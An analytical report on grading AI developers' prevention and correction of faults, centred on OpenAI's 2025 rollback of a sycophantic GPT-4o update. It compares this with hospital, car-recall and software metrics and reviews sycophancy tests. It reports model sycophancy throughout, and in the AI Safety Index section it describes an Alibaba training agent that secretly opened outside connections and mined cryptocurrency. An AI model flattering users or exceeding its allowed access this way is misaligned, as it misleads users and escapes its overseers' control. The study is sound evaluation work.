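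Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 study, in which she expected better-led teams to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have done so, and the rate ranged across the units from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

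Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had *more* detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation between detected errors and staff ratings of the unit's performance was 0.76. Adjusting for the severity of patients' illness made the relationship slightly stronger, so sicker patients did not explain the result.

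Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The correlations between coaching and error rates support her. They were 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

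Edmondson studied only eight units and could not separate how many errors people made from how many were detected, so her data can't show that the open units were safer. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not statistically significant.

Edmondson's warning about counting errors applies well to AI developers. A grader should not assume that a company with no recorded incidents had none, especially if the company does little monitoring or publishes little about it. But a long record of rollbacks isn't a good sign by itself either. Edmondson could interpret her surprising result only because she had chart reviews and an independent observer. A grader would need similar evidence, such as a comparison by outside investigators of a developer's internal logs with the faults it disclosed.

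The April 2025 rollback is also a poor parallel to the hospital errors. Many of those errors might have stayed hidden if staff had kept quiet, whereas ChatGPT's users had already made the flattery public. OpenAI's June 2025 rollback of o4-mini is a closer parallel, because the company's own monitoring detected the problem. That case would better support a defender's claim that OpenAI looks for faults, but the company left it out of its survey answer.

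OpenAI may have had something like the open climate Edmondson describes before the April launch, since some testers voiced their unease. That is a good sign about the staff. But the company released the model despite those doubts, and speaking up protects users only when the people in charge act on it.

### What carmakers learn from recalls

If a rollback makes a developer safer afterwards, a forward-looking grade should take that into account. Car recalls offer some evidence on whether companies learn in this way. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied every recall from 1966 to 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States, examining how each company's past voluntary and mandated recalls affected its later recall rate. In theory, a company could learn more from either kind. It might investigate more seriously when it acts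 by choice, but an outside order might jolt it out of complacency.

Voluntary recalls led to a larger fall in later mandated recalls than mandated recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to carmakers learning less deeply from mandated recalls. The effect differed between carmakers with a broad range of cars and specialised ones. But the researchers' measure leaves another explanation open, because a carmaker that gets better at recalling cars before the regulator steps in will have fewer mandated recalls even if its cars are no safer.

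A later study used injuries as an outcome, which is closer to what a safety grader wants to know. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) analysed 459 yearly observations of 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011. Increases in the size of a company's recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because its cars became more reliable. The researchers argue that a large recall forces a company to look for the cause because it is harder to dismiss as a fluke than a small one. The gain in reliability was smaller for brands that already had a good reputation and larger for companies whose models shared more parts and factories.

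The April rollback was large and embarrassing, like the recalls that prompted carmakers to learn. OpenAI's models may also share training methods and tests, much as cars share parts, which would let a lesson from one model improve the next. But the distinction between voluntary and mandated recalls is harder to apply. No regulator ordered OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o, yet public ridicule left it little choice. Governments have since begun to intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, though it used export controls and cited national security, unlike a recall over a defect.

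Haunschild and Rhee studied 34 years of recalls, but OpenAI's known rollbacks are too few and too recent to show whether each one has made the next less likely.

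## The case for scoring prevention and correction separately

OpenAI's critics and defenders mostly agree on what happened in April 2025, but they disagree about whether releasing a faulty model matters more than withdrawing it a few days later. A grader who gives a single mark decides that question for readers. Separate marks for prevention and correction can show that OpenAI let the fault reach its users and then removed it quickly, so readers can decide which they care about more.

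### What a count of rollbacks leaves out

The number of rollbacks to expect from a developer in a year is

$$R = N \times f \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of updates it releases, $f$ is the share of them that are faulty, and $r$ is the share of faulty updates that it reverses. Better prevention lowers $f$, and better correction raises $r$. With made-up figures, two very different developers can end up with the same $R$:

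| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates a year | 20 | 20 |
| Share that are faulty | 5% | 30% |
| Share of faults reversed | 90% | 15% |
| Rollbacks a year | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Faults left in service | 0.1 | 5.1 |

The two developers have the same number of updates and rollbacks, so a grade based only on those counts would treat them equally, whether it penalized rollbacks or rewarded them. The same record fits any combination in which $f \times r$ is 4.5%, where $f$ is the share of updates that are faulty and $r$ is the share of faulty updates that are rolled back. At one extreme, 4.5% of the developer's updates are faulty and it reverses every one. At the other, all 20 updates are faulty and, on average, 19.1 of them stay in service.

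The two developers also expose their users to faults for very different lengths of time. Suppose a rollback takes five days and an unreversed fault lasts until the next update, about 18 days later. Reversed faults are then in service for 4.5 days a year at each developer. Unreversed faults add about 2 days at developer A and 93 at developer B. The second assumption favors B, since the next update may well inherit the fault.

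To score prevention and correction separately, a grader needs estimates of $f$ and $r$, and developers publish neither. Release notes give a rough value for $N$, and a rollback of a popular model is hard to hide. But the grader still lacks the total number of faults, including those that nobody reversed.

Biologists have a method for counting animals they can't all catch, and it could also estimate how many faults a developer's models have. Suppose outside testers find ten faults over a year, the developer's own log lists eight, and four are on both lists. The testers found half of the faults in the log. If they also found about half of all the faults, the total is around 20. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same obvious faults. It also requires access to the developer's log, which graders rarely have. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information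 and says it can't verify what individual companies claim.

### How the AI Safety Index grades incidents

The closest existing equivalent to a score for correction is "Major Safety Incidents & Response", an indicator the Institute added to the Current Harms domain of its index in July 2026.

The Institute describes the incident indicator as a "reality check" on what companies say about safety. Reviewers receive a sheet for each company that describes one or more incidents and usually the company's response. The table below lists one incident from each sheet, with the company's Current Harms grades from that edition and the one before. Several entries are allegations that the companies dispute.

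| Company | What went wrong | How the company responded | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers used its coding tool against about 30 targets | Banned the accounts, notified victims and published a report | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | It banned but did not report a user who later killed eight people | Defended the decision, then apologised and loosened its rules for contacting police | C- | C |
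| Google DeepMind | A father alleges that Gemini drove his son to suicide | Said Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line many times | C | C |
| Meta | Court filings allege that minors could use romantic chatbots | Called the account inaccurate and selective | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state body said it collected more data than users had authorised | Gave reporters no immediate reply | D | C- |
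| Alibaba Cloud | An AI agent mined cryptocurrency during training | Published the findings after a firewall caught it | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Grok made sexualised images, some of children | Blamed users, then set limits that left gaps | F | F |
| DeepSeek | It left a database of over a million records open | Secured it in about 30 minutes but never replied to the finders | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | Hackers stole 450 repositories of code and training data | Confirmed the breach and said user data was unaffected | – | F |

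The Institute's evidence divides fairly easily into a fault and a response, so a reviewer could score each separately. The incidents are harder to compare. Mistral was the victim of a break-in, which is evidence about its computer security but provides little about how its models behave. DeepSeek fixed its leak very quickly but said nothing to the people who had found it, so even a separate score for correction would have to cover both speed and communication.

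Each reviewer gives the company a single letter grade for all of Current Harms instead of marking each indicator, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much an incident lowered a company's grade or how much a good response raised it again.

It is unclear, for example, why OpenAI's grade rose from C- to C in the first edition whose evidence included a sheet of incidents, several of them deaths. The reviewers may have liked OpenAI's responses, its models may have done better on the benchmarks, or the reviewers may have weighed the evidence differently than in December. One of the seven reviewers was also new to the panel.

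A company's response to an incident probably has little effect on its overall grade. If a reviewer weighted all nine Current Harms indicators equally, the incident indicator would make up a ninth of the domain grade. The domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, so the indicator would make up about 2% of the overall grade. Moving a company from an F to an A+ on this indicator would raise its overall score by about 0.08 on a scale that runs to 4.3. If the response counted for half of the indicator, a perfect response would add about 0.04 more than a terrible one.

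Even a small change in score can alter the letter grade. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July, which turned a C+ into a C on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, although the full report's text still lists the 2.28 as a C+. A reader who saw only the letters might think something important had changed at the company.

### Did the reviewers reward a good response?

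The grades given to Alibaba Cloud and xAI seem to show that a good response earns credit. During a training run, an Alibaba agent called ROME began probing internal networks without being told to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. A firewall flagged the traffic, and the researchers described the episode in a paper. The reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" it, and the company's grade rose from D+ to C-. xAI, whose image generator produced sexualised pictures of real people, got an F.

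There is good evidence that incidents affected xAI's grade. On three of the four sets of benchmarks in the domain, xAI's average score was identical to Google DeepMind's:

- 0.87 on HELM Safety, a Stanford test of resistance to harmful requests
- 0.77 on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies
- 0.57 on TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness.

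xAI did better on the fourth, a collection from the Center for AI Safety, but Google DeepMind still got a C. Some of the gap may come from watermarking, since Google marks the text and images its models produce and the Future of Life Institute found no such system at xAI. But the Institute says documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results, and the reviewers criticised xAI specifically for the images.

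It is much less clear that xAI's response made any difference. The company already had an F in December 2025, before the images and the indicator existed, so its grade couldn't fall further. The criticism the Institute quotes is about what Grok produced, not how xAI dealt with it.

Alibaba's higher grade has other possible explanations too. Its model had the highest HELM Safety average, 0.98, of the eight companies with a score, and the reviewers called its benchmark results stronger than expected. Alibaba's agent also misbehaved during training, whereas Grok's images reached the public. A reviewer who looked only at the harm, and not at how the companies responded, would still have ranked Alibaba above xAI.

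The evidence on Alibaba's response also seems to contain a mistake. The Institute's sheet for Alibaba lists five emergency measures, including a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, and attributes them to the company survey. But Alibaba did not return the survey, and the five measures match Z.ai's answers. If the reviewers worked from this sheet, they may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's preparations. A separate, published mark for correction would make such a mistake easier to notice, because Alibaba's mark would look too high for a company that had told the Institute nothing about its emergency plans.

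### Where the rollback fits in the index

The Institute added an indicator about how companies respond to faults but kept its Current Harms grading scale, which runs from no meaningful safety failures at A to widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms at F. The scale has no criteria for how quickly a company noticed a fault, whether it disclosed the fault, or what it changed afterwards.

One reviewer could count a quick rollback as control of harm, while another could object that the domain covers outcomes and that incident response is a process. Both would be following the instructions, and the Institute would average their grades.

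The GPT-4o rollback is also oddly placed in OpenAI's incident sheet. It comes after a poisoning case, two shootings and two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, under "Internal Incident Response", where the Institute repeats the company's survey answer that the mechanism worked. A reviewer would therefore see the withdrawal as evidence of a safeguard but would not see the faulty update listed as an incident. None of the other eight sheets treats a withdrawn update as an incident either, and OpenAI's doesn't mention the company's June 2025 rollback of o4-mini.

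The Institute could defend this, because the indicator covers incidents with serious actual or potential harm and the public evidence about the April update consists largely of screenshots. But if the fault was too minor to count as an incident, withdrawing the update is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a major one. If the fault was serious enough for the withdrawal to earn credit, it should also count as a failure. Under a different domain, the Institute reports one reviewer's view that sycophancy contributes to some of the largest harms AI has already caused, including psychosis and suicide, so that reviewer presumably would not have considered the fault minor.

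Elsewhere in the index, the Institute covers prevention more fully than correction. The Risk Assessment domain is largely about testing before release. Its six indicators cover tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for drawing them out, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review, outside testing, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. No domain is devoted to correction, which is split among the incident indicator, an Information Sharing indicator on reporting serious incidents to governments, and the monitoring criteria in Safety Frameworks.

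Even a separate prevention score would leave out much of the April case. Most of the six Risk Assessment indicators concern severe dangers, so a company could do well on all six without ever testing whether its chatbot flatters people. To cover ordinary updates, the prevention score would need to include tests of everyday behaviour.

In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute had not replaced this edition and still listed it among its recent projects. SaferAI's ratings cover written policies. Stelling and colleagues divide their criteria into four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. This division could show that a company has written more about testing than about what it will do when a test misses something, but it could not show whether the company has ever reversed anything.

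### Complications and deaths in surgery

Hospitals have a similar problem with deaths after surgery. A hospital may have a high death rate because many of its patients suffer complications or because its staff fail to save those who do. The death rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009) separated them in *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery*. They used records of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in the United States between 2005 and 2007. They ranked the hospitals by death rate, after adjusting for how risky the patients were, and divided them into five groups. The best and worst groups compare as follows:

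| | Lowest death rates | Highest death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Patients in the worst hospitals were about twice as likely to die, yet they had slightly fewer complications overall and only slightly more major ones. They were much more likely to die after a major complication. Researchers call the death rate among patients who have a complication *failure to rescue*, as defined in *Complications, Failure to Rescue, and Mortality With Major Inpatient Surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009).

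Multiplying the rates gives a rough idea of how much each ability mattered. In the worst hospitals, about 3.9% of patients had a major complication and died (18.2% of the 21.4% who had one). If those hospitals had reduced major complications to the best hospitals' rate, the figure would have fallen to about 3.5%. If they had instead matched the best hospitals at saving patients with major complications, it would have fallen to about 2.3%.

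Payers and regulators focused on complication rates at the time. Those rates barely differed between the best and worst hospitals, so patients would have learned little about their chances of survival from a grade based on them. The two measures also suggest different remedies. Earlier research had linked better surgical outcomes to nurse staffing and the use of intensive-care specialists, and a hospital that tracked only complications might have had no reason to examine either.

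The surgical figures don't show that correction matters more than prevention for AI developers, and nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. A rollback also differs from a rescue. Doctors who treat a complication help the patient who has it, while a rollback, like withdrawing a contaminated drug, limits further harm but doesn't treat the people already affected.

Hospitals also know much more about their failures than AI developers do about theirs. A patient with a major complication is usually in a hospital bed, where staff can see the problem. A developer may never learn that a user has taken a chatbot's flattery seriously. Even so, the surgical figures show that two organisations can be nearly equal at preventing trouble and differ widely in how well they deal with it, which is enough to make a combined measure misleading.

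### Failed releases in ordinary software

Software teams have separate measures for how often a release fails and how long they take to recover. The best known come from DORA, a research programme that has studied software teams for more than a decade. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines the *change fail rate* as the proportion of releases that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or an urgent repair. *Failed deployment recovery time* is how long the team takes to recover from such a release.

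OpenAI rolled back one of about five major GPT-4o updates, a change fail rate of about 20%. Recovery took about five days from the start of the release, or about two from the decision to act. A grader could reasonably find the fail rate worrying and the recovery time acceptable for that kind of fault.

The change fail rate measures prevention imperfectly because it counts only the failures that somebody noticed and acted on. Developers A and B from the earlier example would both have a rate of 4.5%, assuming they intervene only by rolling back, because B's five unreversed faults would not count. This matters less for most software, where a bad release tends to crash a page or block a payment and customers complain at once. Users may not complain about a model that flatters them, because flattery can please the people it harms. A grader who used DORA's measures would therefore need another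 way to find the faults that a developer left in service, such as tests by outsiders.

DORA's experience gives some support for keeping the measures separate. According to Harvey (2026) in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, the first study, in 2014, started with four measures of a team's performance: how often it released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly it recovered from failures, and what share of its changes failed. The first three correlated closely enough to form a single measure, but the change fail rate did not correlate significantly with them, so the researchers left it out.

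From 2015, DORA grouped recovery time and the change fail rate together as measures of stability. In 2023 it narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a team's own changes, excluding events such as a power cut at a data centre. It now groups recovery time with measures of how fast a team releases software, and puts the change fail rate in a separate group for instability.

The present grouping makes sense for rollbacks. A team that can send a new version to everyone quickly can usually restore the old one just as quickly. OpenAI's fast recovery in April may reflect its release system more than its caution.

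DORA also provides the best evidence against giving two separate marks. Harvey reports that its five current measures correlate for most teams, with the best teams doing well on all of them and the worst doing badly. If AI developers followed the same pattern, a single mark would lose little information. But the pattern has exceptions, and the Institute grades only nine companies. Only separate measurements can show whether a particular company, such as OpenAI, is an exception.

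Harvey advises against relying on one measure for a complex system and recommends using several, including some that are in tension with each other. He also warns against comparing very different applications and using the measures to compete. This advice complicates grading companies, whether with one mark or two. A change fail rate of 20% might be alarming for a company that makes small monthly adjustments but unremarkable for one that retrains its model from scratch. A grader would have to compare updates of similar size and keep the raw figures beside the marks.

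### Whether someone must combine the marks anyway

Scoring prevention and correction separately may only postpone the decision about how to weigh them. A business choosing between two chatbots has to pick one, a regulator has to decide whether to act, and a newspaper will want a ranking. Experts who have read the evidence may be better placed to do the weighing than a busy reader.

A grader could also avoid choosing weights by grading developers on the number of faults they leave in service, $N \times f \times (1-r)$. This figure correctly puts developer A far ahead of developer B. But calculating it requires estimates of $f$ and $r$, so the grader needs the same evidence as for two separate marks. It also counts a fault that a developer reverses after a week as harmless.

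A third made-up developer, C, shows why that matters. It also releases 20 updates a year, but only 2% are faulty, and it reverses half of those. C therefore ships 0.4 faulty updates a year and leaves 0.2 in service, while A ships 1 and leaves 0.1. If the fault is flattery that slowly makes people dependent, A is safer because fewer of its faulty updates stay in service. But C is safer if the fault is a willingness to explain how to make a weapon, because a user can copy the instructions in the first hour and keep them after a rollback.

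The right way to combine the marks for prevention and correction depends on the danger, which varies between readers. A company that wants a customer service chatbot may care mostly about quick correction, while a government worried about biological weapons should care much more about prevention. A single grade uses the same weights for both, and in the AI Safety Index those weights are the unpublished judgements of several reviewers.

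The Institute could publish separate marks for prevention and correction without giving up its overall letter grade. It already prints six domain grades under each company's overall grade, and its incident sheets describe both faults and responses. Reviewers would have to give one more mark, and they would need a scale for it. Newspapers would still report the overall grade, and the Institute would still have to choose how much each mark contributed to it. But readers who disagreed with that choice could see the two marks and weigh them differently.

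Separate scoring is also difficult in practice because serious incidents are rare. Dividing the evidence in two leaves less for each mark, and a correction mark for OpenAI would depend heavily on one week in April 2025. A grader could state how many events each mark is based on and leave the mark blank when there are none. Tests and drills could supply some of the missing evidence if someone outside the company observed them. On the Institute's July 2026 sheets, OpenAI is the only company with a recorded rollback of a faulty update. For the other eight, a grader's only evidence about the ability to roll back an update would be Z.ai's description of its own tests.

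## Whether checks before launch should have caught the fault

A grader scoring OpenAI on prevention for April 2025 needs to know why a model that users found absurdly flattering within two days passed every check. The release is weak evidence of carelessness if nobody could have foreseen the fault, but strong evidence about how the company makes decisions if staff noticed it and the company released the model anyway.

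### What each check showed

OpenAI used four kinds of check on the update, and OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking.

| Check | What it measured | Launch-blocking? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Not stated | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert testing | How the model's behaviour feels to experienced model designers | No | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
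| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on suicide and health | Yes | Passed |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Not stated | Users seemed to like it |

The update did well in offline evaluations, even though they covered personality, because OpenAI had no scoring rule for sycophancy. An offline evaluation measures only the qualities it has scoring rules for, so a warm, fluent reply praising a hopeless business plan could score well on chat performance.

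The choice of test topics matters too. In May 2026 Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Those figures describe a different company's model a year later, but if GPT-4o's flattery was similarly uneven, tests of maths and coding would have been unlikely to reveal it.

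OpenAI had designed the safety evaluations mainly to test whether a model would help a malicious user hurt somebody else. Flattery may instead hurt the user, who usually means no harm. The questions about suicide and health were more relevant to this risk, but a model can handle a direct question about suicide well and still congratulate someone who proudly announces that they have stopped their medication. OpenAI was also extending its tests to hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop launches.

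Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might have exposed the flattery. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

The remaining check was the expert testers, who knew the Model Spec well and whose job was to notice what the automated tests missed. According to OpenAI, sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, but some of them noticed a change in the model's tone and style and were more worried about that.

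### The choice of HH

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries gave a fuller account that November in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of ChatGPT's users.

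Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had by then become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did the vibe check on HH. A member of the team said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This warning was more specific than the one in OpenAI's postmortem. According to the reporters, OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than the vibe check when it made its decision.

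Altman had also received a warning about the versions already in service. In March he and other leaders began getting puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. He asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar". The emails did not concern HH, but they gave managers a reason, a month later, to take a complaint about excessive validation seriously.

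The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the investigation, attributes the decision to a wish to prioritise engagement. The evidence for that motive is weaker than the evidence for the decision. OpenAI says it went ahead because of positive signals from users who had tried the model. A manager might trust such signals because they want growth, or because they sincerely believe that people return to a product when it helps them.

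### Why approval could not reveal flattery

OpenAI's A/B test could not reveal flattery in April because it measured things that flattery can improve. In a simple model, the change in approval is

$$\Delta A = b\,\Delta q + c\,\Delta f$$

where $\Delta q$ is the change in how useful the replies are, $\Delta f$ is the change in how flattering they are, and $b$ and $c$ are how strongly users respond to each. The developer observes only $\Delta A$. If users like flattery, so that $c$ is positive, a two-point rise could come from a more useful model or a more flattering one. It could even come from a model that is less useful and much more flattering. Adding more users makes the estimate of $\Delta A$ more precise but does nothing to separate the two causes.

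Return visits have the same weakness. People may come back because the answers are good or because they have grown attached. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, but frequent visits are still poor evidence that a user is doing well.

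Later experiments came close to reproducing the problem. Cheng (2025) and co-authors found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants on how such replies affect people in a dispute. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that people who dealt with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict, yet rated its replies as better and more trustworthy. An A/B test that collected only those ratings would have favoured the sycophantic model despite its effects on users.

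OpenAI's procedure increased the risk in two ways. First, OpenAI compared several candidates and favoured the one that users liked most. If the candidates were equally useful and differed only in how much they flattered users, this rule would select the most flattering one. Second, OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to test it, so the test would not reveal a fault in the ratings themselves.

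But users do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people compared pairs of replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So $c$ may be small or negative for some topics, and a good A/B result is not by itself a sign of flattery.

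OpenAI could have made the trial far more informative by scoring a sample of replies from both groups for unearned praise. It could also have asked users weeks later whether the advice had turned out well. Because an A/B test assigns users at random, either measure would have shown whether the new version caused a change.

### Tests that existed by April 2025

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for more than two years. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which a user first states his view on, say, politics or philosophy. They found that models trained on human feedback tended to choose answers matching the user's view. This is probably the evaluation Hill and Valentino-DeVries mean when they write that Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022.

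Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved to more realistic requests and to assistants already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran four tests on five assistants:

- They asked for feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, and then asked again with a hint that the user liked or disliked it. The assistants became more positive or more negative to match.
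- They answered an assistant's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, in the case of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust.
- They attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

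Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated which features predicted people's preferences. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful replies. In another experiment, crowd-workers chose between a correction of a misconception and a persuasive reply endorsing it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

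The researchers then examined the *preference model* used to train Claude 2, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer. It favoured the sycophantic reply over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it still favoured the sycophantic reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Anyone planning to train a chatbot on users' ratings could have read these results 18 months before the April update. Some forms of sycophancy fell when the researchers selected replies with the preference model, so the paper did not imply that every use of ratings would make a model worse.

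OpenAI had little excuse for not knowing the work of Sharma and colleagues, who published their code and data and thanked the company for access to its models and credits to run them.

Even the published tests might have missed the fault. The score for biased feedback compares an assistant's feedback on work the user likes with its feedback on work the user dislikes. A model that called everything brilliant would show almost no difference, so it could look less sycophantic than its predecessor. A cruder test that counted how often the model praised a few dozen plainly bad ideas would have suited the April fault better.

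### What later tests can and cannot predict

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote within days of the rollback that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy" (*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, 2025). He also asked what such tests would have shown. Later research suggests that the answer depends heavily on which test is used.

Syco-bench has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts towards the user's position, favours an idea because it is the user's, and plays along with delusions. Models differ substantially on each test, but a model's result on one generally predicts its results on the others only weakly. A developer that ran only one test could get a reassuring score and release a model that failed the rest.

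These behaviours may also arise at different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, before and after their training as assistants. Every base model already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Abandoning a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version that had later training. Testing for this second behaviour is therefore especially important for a company that keeps retraining the same model.

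Real users also have a history with the chatbot. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without material from those conversations. A memory profile summarising the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The April update included changes to memory, so an offline test on conversations without user history could have underestimated its flattery.

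Conversation length is another difficulty. According to *SPINE* (2026), earlier studies relied mainly on isolated replies or short series of objections. *SPINE* runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each new challenge in response to the model's last reply. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) aimed for more ordinary conversations, in which a simulated user sends five messages and the model replies to each. A second model judges whether the tested model gave way without good reason, praised too much or recommended more than the evidence supported.

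Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models on 390 such scenarios. Sycophancy rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. That figure somewhat overstates how much short tests miss. Each scenario has five replies, so 80% of failures would come after the first even if they were spread evenly, and the researchers wrote the scenarios so that pressure would build. They also drafted two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed only one version, they kept that one. The rates therefore do not estimate how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use.

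A developer can also overcorrect. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the eight models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27% to 3%, but all of the models more often ignored or distorted the feelings users had shared. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 42% of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5%. A launch check that scored only sycophancy would have recorded a clear improvement.

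The limits of short tests do not excuse the April release, because many of the embarrassing replies seem to have followed a single request. When someone asked about a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", which a short test could have caught. Longer tests matter more for cases in which people talked to ChatGPT for weeks and gradually lost touch with reality.

OpenAI has since developed a method that resembles real use more closely. It has the candidate model write new replies to past conversations and counts the bad ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had begun using the method before launches. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method was evaluated on four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.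 For GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at data from real use.

The method did fairly well on the changes that mattered most, those where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that the method beat estimates based on the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, and estimates from deliberately challenging prompts in all 4. There were few comparisons, and OpenAI was evaluating its own method. But the paper also reports that public collections of chats gave informative predictions, so outsiders could try the method without OpenAI's logs.

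A simulation of this kind needs past conversations, a candidate model and a way of scoring the replies. In April 2025 OpenAI had the conversations and the candidate, but no launch test that scored flattery.

### How much hindsight explains

A defender who accuses the critics of hindsight can add that a chatbot can go wrong in many ways and no company can test for them all. The Model Spec alone contains many rules. OpenAI also thought it was making a modest update to a model that had been in service for almost a year.

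OpenAI had a written rule against this fault and was already working on evaluations for it, so that defence is less convincing than it would be for an obscure fault. Some of the concern was much older. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an early model in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. In an interview after the event, she told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

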